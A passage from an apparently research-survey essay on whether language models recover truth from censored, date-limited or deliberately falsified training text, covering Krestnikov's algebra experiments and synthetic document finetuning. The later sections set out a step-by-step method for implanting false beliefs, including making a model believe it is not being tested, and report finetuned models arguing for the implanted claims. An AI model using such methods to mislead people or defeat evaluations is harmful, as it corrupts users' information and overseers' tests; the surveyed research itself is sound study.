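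These results fit the corpus-bound position, since the models predicted events well only for years their sources covered. But the court annals are a hard test of foresight because they consist largely of names, dates and appointments, so a model that had correctly predicted a foreign invasion would save very few bits on them. Levine and colleagues used broader material, nearly 5,000 New York Times descriptions of historical events. On these, Talkie's code length per byte also rose after its cutoff, most sharply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of that rise may come from new vocabulary rather than failure to predict the events.

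### Whether a model can reach a later discovery

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could come up with general relativity on its own. Levine and colleagues propose similar tests using the helicopter, photocopying and Turing's theory of computation, which all appeared in patents or papers between 1935 and 1942. They don't report that talkie came up with any of these. Luo and colleagues mention Hassabis's test as a use for models without leaks, but don't report running it.

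*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt. It argues that success would show a way to find theories with the help of AI, and that failure under controlled conditions would teach us something about AI and physics.

A model's success would be convincing only if its corpus didn't contain the answer or most of the steps towards it. That condition is easy to break. The standard version of GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, "includes some post-1900 data", according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Its physics models had further training on physics texts from before 1905, according to the card for their starting point, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. By 1905 Planck had proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts, and Lorentz had published equations that Einstein's theory of that year shares.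 A model trained on this work would have much less left to discover. The developer has also trained a line of models only on text from before 1900, which would make a fairer test.

If a date-limited model failed to derive general relativity, the result would be harder to interpret than *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests, because such models are still weak. On the harder part of a school science exam, where guessing would give about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. If a model can barely answer school questions, we can infer almost nothing from its failure about whether the evidence was in its corpus.

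Talkie's most interesting success was on a much smaller problem. Levine and colleagues gave it examples of programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. It had to work out that decoding reverses encoding, but it didn't recover an omitted invention, because the examples supplied the language. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example.

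Modern models can't replace date-limited ones in these tests, because their training text includes the outcomes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, using three historical cases, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names but only 48% when the researchers disguised them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had apparently recognised the historical cases rather than reasoned its way to the answers. Relativity was the exception, with a score of 100% in both conditions, which the paper attributes to a formula that is recognisable even when its symbols are renamed.

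People have occasionally made discoveries from published text alone. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, often have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other, but Swanson put their findings together and suggested that fish oil might help these patients. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) credits his work with the idea that recombining published evidence can anticipate findings that experiments later confirm. This supports the recovery position, because the connection was in the medical literature before anybody stated it. But Swanson needed only two links, and he had a good idea of what kind of connection was worth looking for.

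### Models trained on text that a state controls

State censorship selects text by topic and opinion instead of by date. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word vectors trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that must follow Chinese censorship rules, with vectors trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. "Democracy" was closer to "chaos" in the first set and closer to "stability" in the second. The vectors reproduced the slant in the text, as the corpus-bound position predicts. But word vectors are too simple to represent a censor and correct for its influence, so this result doesn't show what a large language model would learn from the same encyclopedia.

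Studies of current Chinese chatbots can easily seem to show that censored facts leak through. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They chose 90 questions that the models often answered falsely, but the models occasionally answered the same questions correctly.

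This doesn't show that the models recovered facts missing from their corpus. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that their developers trained them to suppress it. Nobody has shown that the developers removed these facts from the pretraining text, and the kind of facts involved suggests that they didn't. For a question about how people in China remember the protests, the correct facts include "Tank Man" and the "Goddess of Democracy". If a model produces names like these, they must have appeared somewhere in its training text.

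Two further results fit suppression of known facts better than recovery of missing ones. Methods that supplied no information about the censored subjects increased the number of correct facts in the Qwen3 models' answers, although none eliminated the false answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, further training on unrelated text did not help models that had never seen the missing biology. The Qwen3 models were also almost as accurate as an uncensored model at identifying which of their answers were false.

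Evidence from a model's written reasoning needs more care. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, to comment on 646 topics on which China had censored articles. For 72 of them, the topic's key terms appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer. None of the 20 uncensored topics used for comparison produced this pattern. The pattern shows that the answers avoided the subject, but the key terms were already in the question, so a model could repeat them in its reasoning without knowing anything about the event.

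Testing recovery properly would require training a model only on a state's own newspapers and books, then asking it about events that those publications never reported. A chatbot trained on text from around the world and then trained not to discuss certain topics can't provide this test.

### Reading an enemy's propaganda

During the Second World War, analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission studied state-controlled German radio and newspapers to work out what the Nazi government was planning. In *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, George (1955) describes how they tried to infer the strategy behind the propaganda and the policy calculations behind that strategy.

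Alexander George, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, later checked the analysts' conclusions. The CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of his 1959 book, reports that he compared their inferences with German war documents that became available afterwards. He could score only some of the inferences this way, but the comparison is much better evidence of their accuracy than the analysts' own impressions.

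Part of their success must have come from what they knew apart from the broadcasts. Suppose German radio talks about "elastic defence" in 60% of the weeks before a retreat and in 5% of other weeks, and that a retreat follows one week in 20. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a retreat is coming when an analyst hears the phrase:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 39\%.$$

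An analyst can estimate the 60% and the 5% by comparing old broadcasts with retreats she knows about from Allied reports. A model trained only on broadcasts that never admit a retreat can't make this comparison. It could learn which phrases tend to follow "elastic defence", but not which military events do.

The analysts also knew that the broadcasts came from a government that was fighting a war and wanted to reassure its public. They had lived under a different government and read a freer press, so they knew what ordinary reporting looked like and could correct for the selection, as the reader of the harvest figures could. And they could check their predictions against events. If they predicted an offensive in May and none came, they could revise their method, whereas a model in training is scored only on how well it predicts the next words of the broadcast.

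Propaganda can reveal more than the state intends. Suppose German newspapers report only victories, and name the towns where they took place. The first is at Stalingrad, about 2,200 kilometres from Berlin, the next at Smolensk, about 1,250 kilometres away, and a later one at Warsaw, about 520. A model that has learned from other text roughly where these cities are could infer that the army is retreating. The censors could prevent this by leaving out the towns' names, but the reports would then be much less convincing.

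George's comparison with the German documents tested the analysts' conclusions, which drew on both the broadcasts and everything else they knew. He would have needed a second group of analysts, with the same Allied reports but no German radio, to find out how much the broadcasts contributed. Finding out how a text-only model might do would have taken a third group who had the German radio but had never heard from anyone outside Germany.

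## Whether training favours truth over a consistent falsehood

German and Allied newspapers gave different accounts of the same battles. If training favoured the true account whenever a corpus contained both, fabricators would have to overcome that preference as well as write the false text. Krestnikov tested for this preference mainly with school mathematics, where nobody disputes which answer is correct.

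He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One example is to expand and simplify $3(2x+5)-4x$, and the correct answer is $2x+15$. In one version of the corpus the errors were random, so a wrong solution might contain a mistake at some step and end with $2x+11$. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as $a(b+c)=ab+c$, which gives $2x+5$ in the example.

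### Counting every possible wrong answer

The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong answer from the corpus. This favours the correct answer when the errors vary. Suppose half the texts in a corpus say that 7 × 8 is 56, and the other half are split evenly between 54, 55, 57, 58 and 63. A model that copied these frequencies would give 56 a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%. In a comparison with any one wrong answer, 56 would win with 50 of the 60 percentage points, or 83%, even though the wrong answers together are as probable as 56.

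Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that his error generator could produce, and calculated

$$\text{share of the correct answer} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + p(\text{wrong}_1) + p(\text{wrong}_2) + \dots}$$

In the example this is 50 out of 100, so a share of 50% means no preference.

At 86 million parameters, the largest size in his main experiment, the correct answer had 59.0% of the probability against random errors. The figure was 59.4% on a separate corpus in which each problem appeared only once, solved either correctly or wrongly. The usual test compares the correct answer with only the wrong answer in the corpus. On that test, the correct answer had 77.6% of the probability and ranked higher in 87.4% of the comparisons. The test therefore overstated the advantage over chance by a factor of three to four.

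The correct answer's share was 48.8% against a consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter on average, which tended to give them more probability. The models modestly favoured truth over scattered errors, but not over this kind of consistent falsehood.

The result for random errors is less certain in smaller models. On the main corpus, no model below 86 million parameters favoured the correct answer, but on the other corpus, models did so from 12 million parameters. A small model may also score below 50% because it can't do the mathematics, whatever its preference.

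### Why good prediction doesn't require a preference for truth

An ideal predictor of these corpora would assign the correct answer a probability of exactly 50%, because half the solutions are wrong. Like the ideal predictor in the Warsaw example, it would imitate its corpus even if it had worked out which answer was correct.

A preference for truth would even make its predictions slightly worse. With right and wrong solutions equally common, encoding which kind comes next takes 1 bit. A model that always put 59% on the correct kind and 41% on the other would need, on average,

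$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.59 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.41 \approx 1.02 \text{ bits}.$$

The difference is tiny, but minimising code length still favours removing it. This is a problem for the view that prediction produces a preference for truth. It matters less to the recovery position, which requires only that the model be able to work out the truth, not that it state the truth in every context.

The 59% might not reflect a preference. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to the correct answer and 50% to wrong answers, including 15% to wrong answers that the generator never produces. The measure excludes that 15%, so the correct answer's share would be 50 out of 85, or 59%. Krestnikov checked the measure on a model trained only on correct solutions, and at 86 million parameters the model gave the correct answer 99.7%. But he acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a bias in models trained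 on contradictory text.

Someone using these models would still get more correct answers if the errors in the training data were random rather than consistent. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write solutions by always taking the most probable next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. Random errors divide the probability among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most probable one even if training does not favour truth.

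### The evidence for compression that Krestnikov withdrew

If training favoured whichever system was shorter to describe, a complicated falsehood should lose to the truth by more than a simple one. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that used between 1 and 64 stored constants. The results at 86 million parameters show how the usual test could have misled him:

| Constants in the false rule | Correct answer's share against the one error in the corpus | Correct answer's share against every possible error |
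|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

In the middle column, the truth does better as the falsehood gets longer, but this is weaker support for the compression argument than it looks, because the last column doesn't rise. More constants meant more possible wrong answers, and the models couldn't predict which one would appear, so they gave less probability to each.

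An experiment with several competing false rules had a similar result. With ten rules assigned to problems at random, the smallest model ranked the correct answer above the particular wrong one about 90% of the time. But the correct answer's share against all the wrong ones fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten.

Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the falsehood's description length, and with it his experimental evidence that compression is the mechanism. He also withdrew his first version's claims that consistent errors push the truth below chance and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. The withdrawals leave the compression argument without the direct support that his early results seemed to provide, but they don't refute it, because he never measured how a model stores either the true system or the false one.

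The top row of the table is an exception to Krestnikov's main finding. A false rule with one constant is as consistent as the rule for expanding brackets, yet the correct answer received 55.6% of the probability when compared with the false one. The preference was larger in smaller models, at 63.0% with 12 million parameters, and the solutions were too similar in length for that to explain it. Krestnikov leaves open what distinguishes this rule from the others. His experiments therefore show that a model can give a consistent falsehood as much probability as the truth, but not that this happens with every consistent falsehood.

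### Falsehoods with a pattern that a model can learn

In another experiment, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how the corpus chose among them. The wrong answer to a multiplication was the true product plus an error from a table of ten. In the easiest version to learn, the last digit of one of the numbers determined the error, so every problem with a number ending in 3 might have an answer that was 7 too high. He ran this with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters and calculated the correct answer's share on new problems:

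| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By a pattern in one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the pattern depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 50%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, the models never learned it, and the share stayed above 50%, as with random errors. So how well a model can predict the falsehood seems to matter more than how long the falsehood's description is. But Krestnikov notes that the result is still consistent with a preference for whatever compresses better, because a pattern that is easy to learn also takes less space to store.

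At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had about 65% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that fitted the pattern, so the bottom row doesn't show that the models favoured the falsehood. Together, the averages imply that roughly 43% of the total probability went to the correct answer, 24% to the wrong answer that fitted the pattern, and 33% to wrong answers that fitted neither rule. A model that had fully learned both rules would have put about 50% on each of the first two answers and nothing on the rest. These models seem to have been partly confused, and Krestnikov says his data can't separate lower confidence in the correct answer from a shift towards the false system.

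No row in the table shows a steady trend across a sevenfold increase in model size, which also counts against the idea that larger models will sort truth from falsehood by themselves. However, the training runs were short, with each model trained on a sample less than half the size of its corpus, and the largest model was far smaller than a commercial one.

### When most of the text is false

Fabricators can also make a falsehood more common than the truth. Krestnikov varied the proportion of false text with his smallest model, which has 3.5 million parameters, using the same false rules throughout:

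| Proportion of false text | Pairs in which the model preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

Each problem had only one possible wrong answer, so splitting probability among wrong answers can't distort these figures. A modest majority was enough for the consistent falsehood to win most comparisons.

Random errors need a much larger majority than a consistent falsehood does before a model favours them over the truth. When 80% of the text was wrong but the errors were random, the same small model still ranked the correct answer above a given error in 64% of pairs, though this figure comes from a single run. The result reflects competition between the errors rather than a proven preference for truth, but the advantage is still useful to somebody who wants correct answers.

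Researchers have used the same effect to get models to outperform their sources. *Transcendence* (2024) describes chess models that were trained only on games by players below a certain rating but could play better than any of those players. A model can do this if it always chooses the move to which it gives the highest probability. This works like a majority vote, which filters out the players' individual mistakes.

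In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-2 on paragraphs about a fictional world from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The corpus thus contained more of the truth than any single expert knew, and the model could report it without any general preference for truth.

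The vote favours the truth only if the errors differ. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that image classifiers could learn handwritten digits even with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. The errors could cluster on particular wrong digits, as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any other. Performance got worse once the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. A vote can't remove a false story that a fabricator repeats throughout a corpus.

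Abreu and colleagues point out that honest sources share misconceptions too. They found that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose one person in ten knows the truth about a medical condition and the other nine believe the same myth. If that person writes about it 20 times as often as each of the others, 20 of every 29 statements will be true. If a curator leaves out that person's writing, the remaining statements will all repeat the myth.

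### Why large models tolerate bad text

Real corpora contain a lot of text that is worse than wrong algebra. Developers usually remove most of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that a large enough model with enough training does better without any filter. The researchers took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They measured how well models trained on each version predicted cleaner text. Small models did better with filtered data. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best with the whole sample, if they trained on it for long enough.

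Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added two kinds of rubbish: strings of invented words, which large models learned to tolerate, and web pages with their words in random order. With enough training, the 330-million-parameter model benefited from most amounts of the shuffled text. When the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original sample, the model did slightly worse without further training. The researchers explain that shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" together. This supports the recovery position's claim about traces, since even text without grammar can carry information about the world, much as word counts in newspapers helped to locate American cities.

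The models could use the shuffled text partly because they could recognise it. It gave no advantage in predicting the first word of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the rest is in order. A larger model may be able to keep bad text separate from good text, so that learning to predict one doesn't worsen its predictions of the other.

A false statement in ordinary prose can look just like a true one. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. They accept that false text could do harm if it looks just like good text, but argue that Common Crawl contains little such text. They matched web pages to questions by keyword and had a language model judge which pages supported the correct answer and which contradicted it. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the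 correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0.00.

This is reassuring about the web but not about a corpus curated to mislead. Mohri and colleagues also analyse an idealised model whose prediction depends on how many similar passages support each answer. In that model, a filter improves the prediction only if it keeps a larger proportion of the correct passages than of the wrong ones. A censor's filter does the opposite. If a censor deleted 95% of the pages supporting the correct answers in medical genetics, kept all the pages that contradicted them and added none, the averages would be 0.14 and 0.23, and the correct answers would have only 38% of the support.

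Even for ordinary web text, the case against filtering applies only to very long training. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would overtake training on text selected by one common filter at about $10^{30}$ calculations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Fang et al., in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text could beat one pass over the ten times larger collection it came from. The two results are consistent if loose filtering helps only models trained with enough compute for many passes over everything.

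Plausible false text can also affect models in ways that direct questions miss. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Even when the models no longer repeated the posts' inflated number of arrests, they claimed that people had been arrested for arson. In a separate game that used facts about capital cities, some false training text still influenced the models' decisions after they had answered the direct question correctly. A test like Krestnikov's, which measures only the probability of an answer, could miss this influence.

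### From algebra to a connected world

Krestnikov's false rule for brackets was consistent only because his corpora rarely included anything to check it against. By the rule $a(b+c)=ab+c$, 3 × (2 + 5) is 11, while 3 × (1 + 6) is 9. Both should equal 3 × 7, which is 21. A fabricator defending the rule would have to change multiplication, then everything that relies on it, and could never finish, because the rule gives the same product different values.

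Falsehoods about the world don't have to be self-contradictory in this way. France could have been in the Pacific without breaking any law of arithmetic, though a fabricator would have to rewrite a lot of history to make the claim consistent. A complete false system is therefore harder to build in mathematics than in most subjects, although a small one that nothing in the corpus happens to test is easier.

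Krestnikov tried adding such tests. In one experiment, he added checks that depended on another area of mathematics to the tasks with consistent errors. With the checks, the smallest model's preference for the correct solution rose from 47.2% to 70.9% of pairs, and the 86-million-parameter model's rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. In another, he mixed correct problems from other areas into a corpus with consistent errors. With a mixture of 25%, the smallest model's preference for correct derivatives rose from 35% to 56% of pairs, but it fell again when he added more.

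These results favour the recovery position most, because they suggest that a falsehood loses its advantage when it has to be consistent with related claims. However, Krestnikov measured them only by comparing pairs of answers, not by comparing the right answer with every possible wrong one. If the checks made the false solutions more varied or harder to predict, the usual test would have overstated the preference for truth, as it did with the rules that stored more constants. For the same reason, the smaller effect in the larger model isn't good evidence that connections matter less in larger models.

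The preference for truth disappeared when the falsehood was consistent with the statements around it. Krestnikov invented a world of 50 things, such as minerals and potions, and 15 rules about how they behaved. When the false version was consistent, the smallest model preferred the true version in only 46.6% of pairs. When a single mapping replaced every name in Wikipedia paragraphs, models of four sizes preferred the original in 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs. These results fit the earlier example of swapping France and Japan throughout a corpus.

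Krestnikov draws no conclusion about whether the model prefers real names from the result of random replacement on Wikipedia, which was about 70%. A typical paragraph contained eight names, each with many possible replacements, so even a model that only copied frequencies would have won nearly every comparison. His method needs a complete list of wrong answers, which nobody can write for most natural text.

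Connected text also differs from his problems in that true statements tend to appear with other true ones, as in a careful encyclopedia, and false statements with other false ones, as on a conspiracy website. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines a very small transformer trained on text with this pattern. The network first memorised facts and later developed an internal signal that separated truth from falsehood. According to the paper, this signal helped it predict the statements that followed.

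Suppose each document contains ten statements, all from a true system or all from a false one, and both kinds of document are equally common. A learner that treated every statement separately would need 10 bits to encode which system each came from, while one that recognised the system from the first statement would need only 1. This saving of 9 bits per document rewards a model for distinguishing the two systems, but if both are coherent, it doesn't indicate which is true. A fabricator could reduce the saving by placing a single falsehood in each of many otherwise accurate documents.

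Truth may even be at a disadvantage where it is irregular. The lengths of real kings' reigns follow no simple rule, whereas a false chronicle in which every king reigned for exactly 20 years would be easy to predict. If training tends to favour what is predictable, a model might learn the chronicle's version for obscure kings whose real dates appear too rarely to memorise. Krestnikov didn't test this, because the truth always followed a rule in his problems.

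*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested a related weakness in models trained on ordinary text. The researchers gave a model examples of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, then tested it on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly. As pretraining went on, performance moved back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility. These models had a connected corpus with far more neighbouring facts than Krestnikov's, but more training on it didn't reliably make them better at distinguishing truth from plausibility.

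## What happens when fabricated documents are added to a model that knows the world

Krestnikov's networks were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge that could count against a false rule. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers add fabricated documents to a model that has already learned from a vast and mostly honest corpus, so there is much more to count against a falsehood. They then test whether the model believes the false claim, meaning only that it behaves as if the claim were true. One use is in safety tests, where researchers might want a model to believe that nobody is testing it and then see whether it still behaves well.

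### How researchers implant a claim

Rowan Wang and others described the method in April 2025. Later that year Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed it further and measured how deeply the implanted beliefs went. One of their false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
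2. Have a language model list types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then think of specific documents of each type, write them and revise them.
3. Finetune the model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it doesn't bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.
4. Test whether it now believes the claim.

The documents for one claim came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four groups:

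| Group | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle technical claims | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
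| Egregious claims | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Belief in the false claim usually emerged with between 2,000 and 10,000 fabricated documents. It became much stronger when the documents agreed with the description of the false world and stated the claim directly. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect, and replacing invented experts with famous ones made no difference. This supports the coherent-fabrication position, since consistency strengthened belief more than the appearance of authority did.

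The variety of the documents also mattered. When the researchers used 40,000 paraphrases of the same description, the model gave the false answer to direct questions but was much less likely to use it in other contexts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models likewise needed varied biographies before they could answer questions about the people in them.

### Testing the belief

Slocum and colleagues first checked whether a model would apply a claim without being reminded of it. They asked the model with the cake claim to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Answers mostly fitted the false claim, except in the egregious group. Even in that group, some claims affected answers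 on distant topics. The gravity claim, for example, changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The researchers then challenged the models in two ways. First, they told the model in a prompt that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly. In another test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions that followed from the claim. The finetuned models usually maintained all but the most implausible claims, and often tried to persuade the second model that they were true.

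Longer reasoning didn't help either. Slocum and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between accepting and rejecting a claim during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This counts against the recovery position, because the model had learned many facts that conflicted with the claims and the prompt told it to look for contradictions. They suspect that developers' training methods don't reward models for questioning deeply held beliefs, though future methods might.

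A model may also believe a claim in one setting and reject it in another. The model with the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified that law as the mistake when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that checking whether finetuning has implanted a belief is about as hard as checking what any other model believes, and that a model might be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues tried to test for role-playing by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It gave the false answer to simple questions, but often dropped the pretence when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The finetuned models didn't, so they were probably doing more than pretending.

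### Truth probes

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations. A truth probe is a linear probe like those that recovered latitude and longitude, but it converts the weighted sum into a probability that a statement is true. They fit the probe on statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to the implanted claim and to the fact it replaced.

On this test, most implanted claims looked true and the facts they replaced looked false, except mainly for the most egregious claims. But Slocum and colleagues got a similar result by putting a false claim in an ordinary model's prompt, and that model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Passing a standard truth probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

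They also built adversarial probes to detect any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. They included implanted true facts so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising which facts had come from synthetic documents.

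These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the events dated after the model's training data and three of the five earlier events. For those events, the researchers found no linear difference between the implanted falsehood and genuine knowledge.

A probe that flags a false claim may be detecting that the claim is surprising rather than that the model disbelieves it. The fabricated documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and one feature the probe relied on seemed to measure how normal a statement was. Asking a finetuned model whether it had any surprising beliefs also often elicited the implanted claim. The language model that wrote the documents had thus left a trace of the fabrication, though this trace would help a reader find the false claim more than work out the truth.

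### Why gravity is harder to change than golf

Egregious claims needed more varied documents than plausible ones. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in the more plausible claims didn't weaken. Across all 24 claims, the probability the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for around 60% of the variation in most of the belief tests.

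The recovery position has a natural explanation, which is that well-connected facts protect one another. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius $r$ under a force proportional to $1/r^n$. Its orbit then takes a time

$$T \propto r^{(n+1)/2}.$$

Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Under the real inverse square law, its year should last $5.2^{1.5} \approx 11.9$ Earth years, which is what astronomers observe. Under an inverse cube law that keeps Earth's year the same, it would last $5.2^2 \approx 27$. The false law also gives the wrong periods for the other planets. By contrast, a false story about Dustin Johnson's career conflicts with some sports reports and little else.

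But basic facts are stated more often and are also better connected, so a model may resist these claims only because it has seen the true versions so often. Comparing the four groups can't separate the two explanations. A better experiment would compare facts that are stated equally often but differ in how connected they are. The height of Everest is famous, but changing it by 50 metres would contradict almost nothing except other statements of the height. If fabricated documents overwrote that fact much more easily than an equally famous but well-connected one, the connections would explain the difference.

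### When familiar facts give way

Other experiments make it doubtful that familiar facts are always safer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 simple facts. Some passages gave the right answer and the rest a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the passages were false, 27–33% when half were false, and more than 55% when 90% or all were false. These detailed results don't support the impression given by the paper's abstract that making half the passages false was enough to reach 55%.

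With an even mixture, about 40% of the answers were correct, 30% were false and 30% were unclear. Krestnikov's smallest model, which had no earlier training, slightly favored a consistent falsehood at the same proportion. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the first model's earlier training on honest text probably explains some of the difference.

Churina and colleagues also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, contrary to the view that familiar facts are harder to change. However, they trained the models only on passages about the chosen facts, with no other text to preserve the models' general knowledge. When asked to justify a false answer, the models at first gave coherent explanations, but after about 1,000 training steps these broke down into loops and fragments. Some of the shift may therefore have come from general damage to the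 models.

Real knowledge also gets into the fabricated documents themselves. One false claim was that the rubber object hockey players hit is a ball rather than a puck. Two of the five sample passages for this claim are about street hockey, where players often do use a ball, so these passages support the false claim without saying anything false.

An earlier experiment also counts against the idea that models resist falsehoods that conflict with common knowledge. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted paragraphs into the finetuning data of PaLM models and measured how long the models remembered their keywords. The models remembered the keywords for more than 10,000 training steps when the paragraphs contradicted common knowledge, but forgot the same keywords much sooner when the paragraphs were ordinary or scrambled.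 The falsehoods also affected unrelated answers: after a model learned that mammals reached the Earth 79 million years ago, it also gave 79 as their running speed.

But remembering a strange statement is different from accepting it, just as a person may remember a ridiculous headline for years without believing it. Sun and colleagues tested recall of five such false paragraphs, not whether a model would still believe them when challenged. Their result does show that later training doesn't quickly erase a falsehood just because it conflicts with everything else, so adding accurate text may not quickly correct a contaminated model.

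### Whether a false belief spreads

If connected facts protect one another, implanting a falsehood firmly should mean changing its neighbours too. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes an experiment on this with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and three egregious claims from the earlier research. One was that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. A truth probe then estimated the probability that the model gave to this claim and to 20 connected statements that it made more likely, such as that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. The average changes were:

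| Implanted claim | 3B: the claim | 3B: connected statements | 8B: the claim | 8B: connected statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| The results of sums depend on where you are | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

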